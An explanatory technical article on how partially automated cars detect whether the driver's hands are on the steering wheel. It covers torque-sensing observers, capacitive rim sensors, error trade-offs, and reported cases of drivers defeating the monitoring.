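# Detecting whether a driver's hands are on the steering wheel in partially automated cars

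## Partial driving automation and the reason for checking the driver's hands

Partial driving automation is a feature of ordinary passenger cars that steers and controls speed at the same time while a human driver supervises. It joins two functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver has chosen, slows the car to keep a set gap behind slower traffic, and speeds it up again when the lane clears. Lane centring adjusts the steering continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. (Lane keeping assistance, a more common and more modest feature, steers only to stop the car from leaving its lane.)

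SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0, which means no sustained automation, to Level 5, which means a car that could drive itself anywhere. Partial automation is Level 2. The US National Transportation Safety Board restates the definition in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the surroundings and has to detect both hazards and failures of the automation.

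These systems still leave a good deal to the driver. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, a slide deck from the research bodies that US car insurers fund, lists some of the gaps. Adaptive cruise control typically ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and it may react too slowly when another car cuts in. Lane centring stops working where there are no lane markings, as in an intersection, and some systems cannot follow a sharp curve. Other gaps are harder for an owner to guess. According to the NTSB, adaptive cruise control on the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual has general warnings about the system's limits but does not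 mention this one.

At Level 3 the car also takes over supervision, within set conditions, and the driver may look away from the road. According to S&P Global (2026), the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2. Few private cars have reached Level 3. BMW and Mercedes-Benz sold Level 3 systems, mainly for German motorways, but in 2026 BMW was discontinuing its system in the facelifted 7 Series and Mercedes-Benz was expected to drop its system from two models. Cars that need little or no human driving mostly belong to ride services. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) found them generally limited to select cities in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. Carmakers and analysts also use the term "Level 2+" for systems that can change lanes or recognise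 traffic lights, but the SAE scale has no such level, and drivers using these systems still have to supervise them.

### Hands-required and hands-free modes

Partial automation can be hands-required or hands-free. In hands-required mode, the car warns the driver when it detects no hands on the steering wheel. In hands-free mode, the driver may let go but must still watch the road. Both are Level 2, and the driver is equally responsible in either mode.

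Ford's BlueCruise system offers both hands-required and hands-free modes, which the NTSB compares on the Mach-E. Hands-required mode works on any type of road with suitable lanes and clear markings, at up to 113 mph. It checks the turning force on the wheel and uses a cabin camera to check the direction of the driver's gaze. If the car detects no force on the wheel for 15 seconds, it shows a visual warning, followed by stronger warnings. Hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, and checks only the driver's gaze. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches back to hands-required mode. The driver has to apply some force to the wheel to turn on hands-free mode.

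Law also decides which mode a driver gets. S&P Global reports that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving, whereas the United States never formally did.

### How common these systems are

Most new cars in China now have partial automation. Guo Shougang, a department head at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said in Beijing on 27 July 2026 that 70.5% of passenger cars so far that year had Level 2 assistance, as 张 (2026) reported in *工信部：2026年我国L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达到70.5%*. Li's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026) specifies that the figure of about 70% refers to new vehicles sold. A more advanced form that follows a navigation route was present in 34.2% of cars. Owners seem to use the assistance, too. Gasgoo's *Combined Driving Assistance Penetration Hits 70%; Huawei Qiankun Exceeds 90%* (2026) cites Huawei's own data, in which 94.6%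 of monthly active users of its Qiankun system drove with assistance in September, but this is weak evidence about owners of other brands.

American figures are older and depend on what one counts. *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an insurers' research body, found adaptive cruise control with lane centring standard on 23% of vehicle model lines for model year 2023 and optional on another 31%, so a buyer could have it on 54%. MITRE (2024) published figures from a data-sharing partnership of carmakers and the US government, and in the list that Collision Repair Mag drew from them, only 34% of model-year-2023 cars had both functions working together. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because HLDI gives a slow-selling model line the same weight as a popular one, but much of the gap is probably due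 to buyers who did not choose the option.

The American share has surely grown since then, so comparing 34% with China's 70% overstates today's difference. S&P Global (2025) put Level 2 at 40% of worldwide sales in 2024 and forecast more than 75% of new US sales by 2032. Hands-free driving is also growing. Ford added half a million BlueCruise vehicles in 2025, and its customers' hands-free mileage rose by 88%, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Ford Says Hands-Free Driving Is Up 88%* (2026). The share is much lower among all cars on the road, many of which are older. HLDI estimated that only 5% of registered US vehicles had the combination in 2023, and it does not expect the figure to reach 95% until after 2050.

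### Why the car looks for hands at all

In a car without automation, a driver who lets go of the wheel soon notices, because the car starts to drift. Lane centring prevents this drift by keeping the car in the middle of its lane whether the driver is alert, texting or asleep. The car's motion therefore doesn't show whether the driver is paying attention until the car meets something it cannot handle, and the driver may then have only seconds to respond.

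Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding windows of opportunity* that drivers more often do things they should not, and for longer, with partial automation on than when driving manually. They also note that drivers believe it is safer to do these things with the automation on. The extra risk would matter less if the systems clearly prevented crashes, but David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), sees little evidence that they make driving safer (quoted in IIHS, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). US investigators have tied fatal crashes to drivers who relied on the automation too much, and some regulators now require carmakers to monitor and warn the driver.

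The car therefore needs evidence that someone is supervising. Mueller and colleagues write that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, and that the best a vehicle can do is infer engagement from behaviour. Hand position is convenient to check because drivers already know their hands belong on the wheel, and because a car with power steering and lane centring usually has a sensor that responds to hands on the wheel. Hands-on detection means any method a car uses to infer whether the driver is holding or touching the steering wheel.

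### From a signal to a timely response

Carmakers use hands-on detection because they want the driver to act in time when the automation fails. The sensor supplies only an electrical signal, and predicting a timely response from it takes four inferences: the signal suggests contact with the wheel, contact suggests control of the steering, control suggests attention to the road, and attention suggests a timely response.

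Inferring hand contact from a sensor's signal can fail because the sensor measures only a force or an electrical change. The system will mistake anything else that produces the same reading for a hand, and it will miss a hand that produces no reading.

A driver can touch the steering wheel without gripping it well enough to steer. A driver with two fingers hooked over the bottom of the rim, or with a forearm resting on it while the hand holds a phone, would have to change grip before swerving.

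A driver can also have control of the car without paying attention, since holding a wheel takes almost no thought and can be done firmly while reading a screen. Consumer Reports' *Ford's BlueCruise Remains CR's Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System* criticizes systems that ask only for an occasional hand on the wheel because the hand does not show that the driver is looking at the road. Looking at the road does not prove attention either, since the driver may be thinking about something else.

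Even an attentive driver may respond too late. Someone who sees a stopped car ahead may expect the automation to brake and wait two seconds to see whether it does. Alcohol slows drivers even when they are trying to pay attention. Some hazards appear too late for anyone to avoid.

Small doubts about each of the four inferences compound, because each inference depends on the ones before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each inference holds 90% of the time when the previous ones hold. All four would then hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), so at least one would fail for about a third of "hands on" signals. Some of those drivers would still react in time, so this is not a failure rate. Experiments and crash records are needed to estimate how often each inference actually holds.

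A driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road closely, and hands-free mode depends on this. It infers attention from gaze rather than from contact and control. It must still infer from that attention that the driver will respond, and the driver's hands may have further to move to reach the wheel.

### Missed releases and false warnings

The car can make two mistakes when it checks for hands on the wheel. In a missed release, it registers hands on the wheel when they are off, which leaves the driver unsupervised. In a false warning, it warns a driver whose hands are on the wheel, which is annoying and can teach drivers to ignore warnings.

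A simple model shows why the two conflict. In it, a sensor gives a reading from 0 to 10, and software counts hands as present when the reading is above a threshold. Hands on the wheel usually give higher readings than no hands, but a rough road can shake an untouched wheel and raise the reading, and a relaxed driver on a straight road may produce a reading near zero. The readings overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some of them. The numbers in this table are made up to show the pattern.

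| Threshold | Hands off, but the car registers them as on | Hands on, but the car registers them as off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 in 100 readings | 3 in 100 readings |
| 2 | 12 in 100 readings | 11 in 100 readings |
| 3 | 3 in 100 readings | 34 in 100 readings |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 nearly eliminates the cases where the car fails to detect that the driver has let go of the wheel, but it also makes the car misclassify a third of the readings from drivers who are holding on. Lowering the threshold reduces these false alarms but makes the car miss more released wheels.

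Real systems reduce this problem by waiting before they warn. Suppose the car warns only after five readings in a row fall below a threshold of 3. If the readings were independent, a driver holding the wheel would trigger the warning less than once in 200 tries (0.34 multiplied by itself five times), while a driver who had let go would still trigger it about 86% of the time. But waiting delays the warning for a driver who really has let go, and one stray jolt can restart the count. Readings are also far from independent in practice. On a straight, smooth road, a driver may hold the wheel still for half a minute, and then every reading in the series is low for the same reason.

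According to Mueller and colleagues, the sensors in the 2020 Tesla Model 3 register hands only when the driver physically moves the wheel, so a driver who holds it without moving it can get a warning. The on-screen message, "apply slight turning force to steering wheel", accurately describes the input the sensors require.

Changing the threshold or the timer reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a signal that separates hands on from hands off more clearly, or a second signal of a different kind. Carmakers use three methods. Torque sensing measures the turning force the driver applies to the steering wheel. Capacitive sensing detects how a hand changes the electrical capacitance of a layer in the wheel rim, so it can register a hand that is not turning the wheel. A driver-monitoring camera estimates where the driver is looking and, on some cars,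 what the hands are doing, which gives some evidence of attention that does not depend on the wheel.

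## Inferring hands from steering torque

Carmakers used steering torque before the other two signals because power steering already measures it to set the level of assistance. Torque is the push on the rim multiplied by the distance from the rim to the centre of the wheel, and it is measured in newton metres (N·m).

### The sensor in the steering column

In a car with electric power steering, a shaft runs from the steering wheel down to the gear that turns the front wheels. A torsion bar, a slim metal rod that twists slightly under load, connects the upper and lower parts of the shaft. When the driver turns the wheel, the tyres resist and the bar twists. A sensor measures the difference in angle between the two ends of the bar, a control unit converts that angle into a torque, and an electric motor adds turning force below the bar. *Outlook for Steering Technology in a Period of Major Changes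 in Mobility* (Naito, 2025) describes a layout in which the control unit also receives the steering angle. The steering system studied in *Haptics based Multi-Level Collaborative Steering Control for Automated Driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) has a torsion bar with a stiffness of 162.72 N·m per radian, so a torque of 1 N·m twists it by about a third of a degree.

Hollmer and Fischer (2023), in *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks*, call torque an inexpensive way to detect hands, since the power steering needs the sensors anyway. Kudale and Zhou (2026), in *Concepts for Steering Wheel Hands-off-detection*, a master's thesis written with Volvo Cars, describe it as a typical early approach. They also describe it as indirect, because the sensor measures the driver's input to the steering and the system has to infer contact with the rim from that.

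Engineers at JTEKT, a Japanese maker of steering systems, see the indirectness of torque sensing as an advantage. In *Hands On/Off Detection Based on EPS Sensors* (EPS is electric power steering), Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues (2020) point out that a hand must grip firmly to pass a steering force to the wheel. A torque reading is therefore evidence that the driver is steering, whereas a touch sensor registers only contact. Nakade and colleagues, who include one of the same engineers, partly agree. They consider torque suitable for detecting that hands are on, but limited for detecting that they are off, because a driver holding the wheel may apply almost any torque, including almost none.

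### From bar torque to driver torque

The sensor measures the twist of the bar, which is not quite the torque from the driver's hands. The difference comes from the steering wheel, which has mass and takes some force to speed up or slow down. Let D be the driver torque, which acts on the wheel from above, and B the bar torque, which resists from below. J is the wheel's moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to spin, and α is its angular acceleration, meaning how quickly its turning speed changes. Whatever torque is left over after the bar has resisted goes into accelerating the wheel:

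J × α = D − B

Rearranging gives the quantity that hands-on detection needs:

D = B + J × α

When the wheel is still, its angular acceleration α is zero and the bar torque equals the driver torque D. When something shakes the wheel, the two torques differ. If nobody is holding it, D is zero and the sensor reads −J × α, which is due entirely to the wheel's inertia.

Friction and gravity also act on the wheel. In the patent *Steering apparatus*, Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues (2020) add terms for both:

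D = B + J × α + b × ω + c × tanh(s × ω) + m × g × r × sin θ × cos β

The term b × ω is viscous friction, which grows with the turning speed ω. The term with c is Coulomb friction, the friction between dry surfaces, which opposes the motion and stays about the same size at any speed. Its sign would flip abruptly each time the wheel reversed, so the patent smooths the change with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a curve that runs from −1 to 1. The parameter s sets how steep the change is.

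The last term corrects for imbalance. If the wheel's centre of gravity lies a distance r from the axis, gravity pulls the heavy side toward the bottom. Here m is the wheel's mass, g is gravitational acceleration, θ is how far the wheel has turned from straight ahead, and β is the tilt of the wheel's plane from vertical. For example, suppose a 2 kg wheel has its centre of gravity 1 cm off the axis and a tilt of 25 degrees. With nobody touching it, the wheel produces about 0.18 N·m of torque when turned a quarter of a revolution, and none when pointing straight ahead, because sin θ is then zero. Cornering at speed has a similar effect even when the wheel is nearly straight, because the car's sideways acceleration pulls on the off-centre mass. The patent includes an optional correction for this.

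The formula requires the steering wheel's angle, but an ordinary column may have no sensor there. The patent's method adds the twist of the bar (the bar torque divided by the bar's stiffness) to the angle of the lower shaft.

### A worked example

For illustration, if a driver rests one hand on the side of a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, and the hand's weight pushes along the rim with a force of 3 N (roughly the weight of a 300 g object), the torque is 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 N·m. If the driver rests the other hand on the opposite side with the same force, the two torques act in opposite directions and add up to zero.

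If nobody is holding the wheel and a rough road shakes it with an angular acceleration of 10 rad/s², the inertia term is 0.035 × 10 = 0.35 N·m, and the sensor registers a torque of that size. The table ignores friction and imbalance, and a minus sign means the opposite direction of turning.

| Situation | Driver torque D (N·m) | Inertia term J × α (N·m) | Sensor reading B (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
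| One resting hand, wheel still | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Two equal hands on opposite sides, wheel still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No hands, wheel shaken | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| One resting hand, wheel shaken the way the hand pushes | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| One resting hand, wheel shaken the other way | 0.57 | −0.35 | 0.92 |

The raw reading is higher for the shaken empty wheel (0.35) than for one of the cases with a hand on the wheel (0.22), so no threshold on the reading can sort them correctly. Adding the inertia term back fixes this, but it doesn't help detect a driver whose hands apply equal and opposite torques, because the net torque is zero.

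The torque from a resting hand also depends on where it sits on the wheel. The hand's weight pulls straight down, so at the three o'clock position all of it acts along the rim. At the top or bottom of the wheel, it acts towards or away from the centre and produces no torque. The same relaxed hand can therefore give 0.57 N·m at the side of the wheel and close to zero at the bottom, where many drivers like to rest it on long trips.

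### The JTEKT method

Moreillon and colleagues built a hands-on detector from the equation of motion. They first showed why the raw torsion-bar signal fails. In a parked car, it easily separated a held wheel from a free one, on a plot spanning only about 0.25 N·m. They then drove over cobblestones at 20 km/h and, in a separate test, had the car steer itself in a continuous weave on smooth asphalt. With hands off, the signal no longer stayed near zero, and the plots needed a scale of 4 N·m or more.

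Their remedy has three stages: an estimate of the driver torque, a threshold and a timer.

To calculate J × α directly, software would have to work out the acceleration from a measured angle, which magnifies every small error in the angle. JTEKT instead uses an observer, a small simulation of the steering wheel that runs in the power steering's control unit alongside the real one. It keeps running estimates of the wheel's angle θ, its speed ω and the driver torque D. At each step it takes the angle φ of the bar's lower end from the motor's angle sensor and calculates what the bar torque ought to be, k × (θ − φ), where k is the bar's stiffness. The gap between the measured bar torque and this prediction is the error, e. The software then updates all three estimates:

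- rate of change of θ = ω + L₁ × e
- rate of change of ω = (D − k × (θ − φ)) / J + L₂ × e
- rate of change of D = L₃ × e

The first two lines are the physics of the wheel plus a correction. The third treats the driver torque as slowly changing and adjusts it using only the error, with no physical model. Engineers choose the constants L₁, L₂ and L₃.

If a cobblestone jolts the lower end of the bar, the motor's sensor measures the movement and the simulated wheel shakes as the real one does. The prediction stays close to the measurement, so D stays near zero. If a hand pushes on the rim, the real wheel moves differently from the simulated one. The error between prediction and measurement grows, and D rises until the two match again. D is then approximately the torque from the hand.

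The constants also determine how quickly the estimate reacts. JTEKT tuned it to the frequency range of a driver's steering, which leaves a small visible lag behind the raw signal. Beving, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *A Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observer for Steer-by-Wire Systems*, put deliberate steering below 2 Hz, or two back-and-forth movements a second.

The estimate still contains errors, mainly from sensor bias and internal friction, since the JTEKT observer leaves out friction and damping. Moreillon and colleagues wanted no missed releases, because if a highly automated car hands control back to a driver who is not holding the wheel, nobody is steering. The threshold therefore has to be above the largest error they saw. The estimate should then never cross it when the driver's hands are off the wheel, so the software can register hands on as soon as it does.

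JTEKT's system waits before reporting hands off, because a driver who is holding the wheel passes through zero torque every time a push to the left becomes a push to the right. A timer starts when the torque estimate drops below the threshold, and the output changes to hands off only if the estimate stays below it until the timer runs out. The engineers lengthened this transition time window until they saw no more false warnings.

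They tested the detector at 20 km/h on the same two surfaces while the driver alternately gripped and released the wheel. On the asphalt, the car steered itself through a weave of 20 degrees either way, once a second. The detector caught every grip and release, with no errors. It took about a tenth of a second to detect hands on and less than two seconds to detect hands off. The specification was a tenth of a second for hands on, so that a driver could take over in an emergency, and less than 15 seconds for hands off, because the United Nations steering regulation that JTEKT designed for allows up to 15 seconds before the first warning. Hollmer and Fischer cite an earlier detector by Johansson and Linder, which fed the torque signal to neural networks and needed up to two seconds to detect hands on and a few seconds to detect hands off.

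The result is good evidence that the inertia correction works. The formula gives a peak wheel acceleration of about 13.8 rad/s² during the weave. With the inertia that Nakade and colleagues list, a wheel with no hands on it would put about 0.49 N·m on the sensor, nearly as much as the resting hand in the worked example, but the detector did not register this torque as a hand.

JTEKT's tests are much weaker evidence about ordinary motorway driving. The plotted runs last about 20 and 30 seconds, at one low speed, and the driver held the wheel firmly, as JTEKT's definition of hands on requires. The engineers say the reliability depends on how well the tuning data represent real driving. The tests also left out the hardest case for a torque sensor, a relaxed hand on a smooth, straight road at high speed.

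### A light grip on a straight road

JTEKT's method assumes that a driver can hardly hold a wheel for long without applying measurable force. The parked-car test supports this assumption, but the hand in that test was deliberately gripping the wheel. Hollmer and Fischer disagree about everyday use, saying that false hands-off messages often occur when the driver doesn't need to apply much force to steer.

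Kia's *Warning and control*, a page from an owner's manual, cautions that the hands-off message may appear if the driver holds the wheel very lightly. Kia's *Hands-off warning*, a 2026 manual page, repeats the caution. Neither page names the sensor, but a torque threshold would produce this behaviour.

Lane centring makes hands even harder to detect from torque. In manual driving, the driver's small corrections generate torque every few seconds. When the car makes those corrections, an attentive driver has no reason to push on the wheel, and the better the car steers, the less torque there is to detect.

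Friction hides some of the small torque that a resting hand applies. Beving and colleagues model steering friction as stronger on a stationary part than on a moving one. The hand has to overcome this static friction in the upper column before the torsion bar twists at all. The patent's formula doesn't correct for this, because its friction term uses a hyperbolic tangent that is zero when the steering isn't moving.

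A hand that applies no deliberate force still changes how the wheel moves. Beving and colleagues describe the arms as adding inertia, damping and stiffness, and the muscles as resisting stretch by reflex. Nakade and colleagues use 0.0177 kg·m² for the driver's inertia, about half that of the wheel itself. If the wheel accelerates at 10 rad/s², arms with that inertia resist with about 0.18 N·m, and the observer includes this in its estimate of driver torque. Even the two equal hands that cancelled out in the worked example would be detectable during this acceleration. A passive hand is therefore easier to detect when the wheel is moving than when it is still, so JTEKT's weaving test, which kept the wheel in constant motion, was a favourable one.

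The car could therefore use its power steering motor to nudge the wheel and measure the response. The same nudge would accelerate the wheel about a third less if the driver's arms added their inertia to it. Moreillon and colleagues cite two earlier patents that work this way but rejected the approach because drivers can feel the nudges and mistake them for poor steering. The only other option within torque sensing is to ask the driver to move the wheel now and then, as Tesla does with its message about slight turning force.

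### Rough roads and late warnings

A rough road causes the opposite error, a missed release. The inertia correction removes much of the disturbance, but its accuracy depends on the constants in the software. If the real wheel's inertia were 10% higher than the assumed value, JTEKT's weave would leave an error of about 0.05 N·m. Friction and sensor bias add to that error, so the threshold has to stay above the total.

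One remedy is to vary the threshold. In *Development and Validation of Hands-off Detection Function for Steering Wheel*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) correct for inertia and damping with two observers, then set the threshold from the vehicle's speed and an estimate of road roughness. In their experiments, this effectively reduced interference from the road. It also means that a driver on a rough road has to apply more force to count as holding the wheel, though the shaking will cause the arms to apply some of that force.

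Huang and colleagues' system can also work when the motor's angle sensor fails. An observer like JTEKT's needs that sensor to track how the lower end of the bar is moving. Without it, the software cannot separate the road's contribution from the driver's, so their system uses the frequencies present in the torque signal instead.

If each false hands-on reading restarts the countdown, even rare ones can delay a warning considerably. Suppose a car warns after 15 uninterrupted seconds of hands off, and jolts cause false readings at random, on average once every m seconds. After the driver lets go, the average wait for a warning is m × (e^(15/m) − 1) seconds, where e ≈ 2.718. The wait is about 17 seconds with one false reading a minute, 26 seconds with one every 15 seconds, and 95 seconds with one every five seconds. Treating jolts as random and independent is crude, but it illustrates how steeply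 the delay grows as the road gets rougher. Kia tells owners that the hands-off message may appear late depending on road conditions.

Steer-by-wire, in which sensors and motors replace the shaft between the steering wheel and the road wheels, may change the balance between these errors. Jolts from the road reach the steering wheel only through a motor torque that the control unit commands, so they should be easier to subtract. JTEKT's steer-by-wire design, as Naito describes it, retains torque sensors at the steering wheel. Beving and colleagues regard such sensors as too costly, and estimate the driver's torque from the angle, speed and torque of the feedback motor alone. Their estimate lagged the true value by only about 14 milliseconds, and a version with a more realistic friction model did better when the wheel started to move from rest. These results come from simulation alone. Beving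 and colleagues also wanted to cancel the passive torque of the driver's arms to improve the steering, whereas for hands-on detection that torque is useful evidence.

### Loads that are not hands

In the equation of motion, D is the total torque acting on the wheel from outside the column, so a knee against the rim or an object fixed to it also produces driver torque. Making the observer more accurate cannot solve this problem, because it already estimates that torque correctly. Kia's manual cautions owners that the hands-off warning may not work properly if they attach objects to the wheel.

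Some drivers exploit this deliberately, and companies have sold products to help them. In June 2018, NHTSA (2018), the US road safety regulator, sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company behind Autopilot Buddy, an accessory marketed for reducing the "nag" of Tesla's hands-on warnings. NHTSA has authority over such aftermarket devices because it treats them as motor vehicle equipment. It gave the company until 29 June to respond and to certify that US marketing, sales and distribution had ended. Heidi King, then the agency's deputy administrator, said the product disabled an important safeguard and could endanger customers and other road users.

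Software could make deception harder by requiring the torque to vary as a driver's does. But an attentive driver with a relaxed grip also produces a nearly constant torque, so this requirement would cause more false warnings. Some safety ratings now test how well a system resists manipulation.

In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a man surnamed Wang, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). After drinking, Wang turned on the car's assisted driving, used an illegally installed device to get around its monitoring, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The device imitated a hand's grip on the steering wheel, according to eNCA's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*, though neither account identifies the type of sensor involved. The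 car stopped near its destination and blocked the road until passers-by found Wang asleep and called the police. A court convicted him of dangerous driving and sentenced him to a month and 15 days in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan, about $580. The Supreme People's Court held that a driver who evades monitoring in this way bears full legal responsibility, even from another seat.

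## Sensing hands by capacitance in the steering wheel rim

A capacitive sensor detects a hand that only rests on the wheel, the case torque sensing handles worst. Mercedes-Benz put one in the E-Class in 2020. According to AI Online's *E-Class Coupe and Cabriolet with new generation of steering wheel* (2020), drivers no longer had to move the wheel to show the assistance systems that they were in control. Kudale and Zhou describe capacitive mats as a common method across the industry. Volvo Cars uses a capacitive mat, sometimes alongside the torque signal.

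### How a hand adds capacitance

Capacitance is the electric charge that two conductors hold per volt between them. In the steering wheel, one conductor is a thin mat under the leather. The other is the driver's hand, which contains enough salty water to conduct electricity. The leather insulates the mat from the hand.

Electronics in the wheel put a small alternating voltage on the mat, which creates an electric field around the rim. When nobody is near, the field spreads weakly towards the metal parts of the car. When a hand closes around the rim, much of the field ends on the skin instead, so the mat stores more charge at the same voltage and more current flows in and out of it. The trade site EE World describes such a mat from the supplier IEE, with electronics that measure the current flowing from the mat towards the car's metal body (vehicle ground).

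Treating the mat and the palm as two flat plates gives a rough value for the added capacitance:

C = ε₀ × εr × A / d

Here ε₀ is a constant of nature (8.854 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre), εr is the relative permittivity of the leather, which describes how strongly it increases the stored charge compared with empty space, A is the contact area and d is the thickness of the leather. For a firm grip that covers 100 cm², through 1.2 mm of leather with a relative permittivity of 3:

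C = 8.854 × 10⁻¹² × 3 × 0.01 / 0.0012 ≈ 221 pF

A picofarad (pF) is a trillionth of a farad. The real rim is curved and the field spreads past the edges of the hand, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

The current also has to get from the hand back to the car, through the driver's body and the seat. That path has a capacitance of its own, in series with the leather, and two capacitances in series combine to less than either:

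1/C = 1/C₁ + 1/C₂

If the path through the seat had a capacitance of 300 pF (an invented value), the sensor would register about 127 pF for the same grip. If the driver then touched bare metal with the other hand, the reading would rise back towards 221 pF with no change in grip. Hollmer and Fischer found that the change in capacitance depends heavily on the driver's body weight, and engineers at Ohio State University report in *A proximity sensor for the detection of hands on a steering wheel* that the same person's hands behave differently in dry and humid conditions. The examples below leave out the return path to keep the arithmetic simple.

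### Removing the wheel's own capacitance

The mat has a large capacitance even when nobody touches it, because the wheel's metal core lies just beneath. A mat of 1,000 cm², with 3 mm of foam (relative permittivity 1.5) between it and the core, would have about 443 pF, twice what the hand adds.

Engineers reduce the core's effect on the measurement by placing a second conductive layer, a shield, between the core and the mat, and driving both layers with the same voltage, so that almost no current flows between them. A patent on USPTO.report describes driving the sensing and shielding layers from one source. The voltages never match perfectly. Infineon's *AS8579 Capacitive Sensor* (2022), the datasheet of a chip for this purpose, allows a difference of up to 1% between the chip's drivers. With a shield under the whole mat and a 1% difference, about 4 of the 443 pF would remain.

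The heating element in a heated wheel is also a conductor close to the surface, and some designs use it as the sensing layer. The AS8579 can do this, according to EE World, so the wheel needs no separate mat.

Software stores the reading of the untouched rim as a baseline, subtracts it from each new reading to remove the capacitance that remains despite the shield, and compares the difference with a threshold. It must update the baseline as heat, age and damp slowly alter the rim's materials. In the unshielded example, a 5% rise in the foam's permittivity would add 22 pF with no hand on the wheel. Infineon limits the drift in its driver circuit's output capacitance to 0.5 pF over temperature and lifetime, so most of the drift probably comes from the wheel.

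The software can safely update the baseline only when nobody is touching the rim, but it needs the baseline to detect touch. Suppose it corrects a tenth of the remaining difference every minute. If a driver holds the wheel steadily and the reading starts 221 pF above the baseline, the difference would fall below a 100 pF threshold after eight minutes, because the baseline would have moved toward the reading with the hands on the wheel. Freezing the baseline during a touch prevents this, but if the driver is already holding the wheel when the car starts, the stored baseline will include the capacitance of their hands.

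### Gloves and a fixed threshold

A glove adds a second insulating layer. A glove 2 mm thick with a relative permittivity of 1.5 has a capacitance of about 66 pF over 100 cm². In series with the 221 pF of the leather, this gives a total of about 51 pF, so the signal falls by more than three quarters even if the driver grips the wheel just as firmly.

The table applies the same plate formula to other cases. The thigh presses on 50 cm² of the rim through 0.5 mm of cloth with a relative permittivity of 1.5.

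| Situation | Added capacitance | Result at a 100 pF threshold | Result at a 40 pF threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand, firm grip | 221 pF | Hands on | Hands on |
| Gloved hand, firm grip | 51 pF | Hands off (wrong) | Hands on |
| Two bare fingers, 10 cm² | 22 pF | Hands off (wrong) | Hands off (wrong) |
| Bare hand held 1 mm above the leather | 63 pF | Hands off | Hands on (wrong) |
| Thigh against the rim | 60 pF | Hands off | Hands on (wrong) |

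Lowering the threshold to accept the glove also makes the sensor accept the hovering hand and the thigh. In this model the sensor cannot distinguish 2 mm of that glove from a 1.33 mm air gap, because the two have the same capacitance. A hand rarely hovers that evenly around a whole rim, so the table overstates how often this would happen. But Kudale and Zhou describe the same difficulty in tuning real sensors, where low sensitivity misses weak contact and high sensitivity can register a hand that is near the wheel but not touching it.

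One remedy is to let the threshold adapt to the driver. Hollmer and Fischer describe a method from the chipmaker Analog Devices that sets the threshold at a percentage of the average peak reading during recent touches. That would help a driver who wears gloves all winter, but they point out that light touches lower the average and therefore the threshold. If a driver rests two fingers on the wheel for long enough, the threshold could fall below the reading from two hands near the rim but not touching it.

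### Wet rims and in-phase and quadrature measurement

Water on the rim conducts current to ground, acting like a resistor in parallel with the capacitor. A simple sensor measures only the total current, so it cannot separate the current through the water from the current through the capacitor.

The two currents differ in timing. If the chip drives the mat with a voltage V × sin(ωt), where ω is 2π times the frequency, the current is

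i(t) = (V/R) × sin(ωt) + ω × C × V × cos(ωt)

The current through the resistance R rises and falls with the voltage (in phase), while the current through the capacitance C runs a quarter of a cycle ahead (in quadrature). To separate them, the chip multiplies the measured current by sin(ωt) and averages over whole cycles, which cancels the cosine part and leaves V/(2R). Multiplying by cos(ωt) instead leaves ωCV/2. Software can then calculate R and C from these two averages.

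For example, suppose the chip applies a 0.5 V wave at 100 kHz to a wet rim that nobody is holding, and the water adds 30 pF and a resistance of 10,000 ohms. The capacitive current is about 9 microamps and the resistive current is 50 microamps. Because they are a quarter cycle apart, they combine to about 51 microamps. A sensor that treated all of this current as capacitive would measure 162 pF, which is above the 100 pF threshold, and would wrongly detect a hand. Using only the quadrature part of the current gives the true 30 pF, well below the threshold.

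The AS8579 measures this way at four selectable frequencies between 45 and 125 kHz. Its successor, the AS8580, works between 5 and 20 MHz (Infineon, *AS8580 Datasheet*, 2025). A capacitor passes more current as the frequency rises, while a resistor passes the same amount, so at 10 MHz the water's resistive current in the example would be only about 5% of its capacitive current.

Separating capacitance from resistance does not entirely remove the effect of water. Infineon notes that moisture changes both, and a circuit would measure the 30 pF in the example as real capacitance. A film of water can also spread a fingertip's contact over a larger area. Some designs therefore measure at several frequencies. The patent *Robust 'hands on steering wheel' classification based on a relative measurement system* uses at least three, and Renesas, in *Intuitive Human Machine Interface (HMI) and Enhanced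 Safety Hands Detection*, advertises a chip that measures capacitance and conductance over a wide frequency range.

The case for the method is weaker with gloves, although EE World reports that its proponents consider it more reliable there too. A dry glove hardly conducts, so the in-phase part adds little, and the quadrature part is still 51 pF. A more precise circuit allows a lower threshold, but the hovering hand exceeds that threshold too.

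### Dividing the rim into zones

A one-piece mat gives a single reading for the whole rim, so ten fingertips and one palm may produce the same value. Splitting the mat into zones shows how the contact is distributed. Mercedes-Benz used two zones in the E-Class. ZF offers a three-zone wheel that recognises different finger grips (*Hands On Detection*), and EE World describes a four-section design by Alps Alpine.

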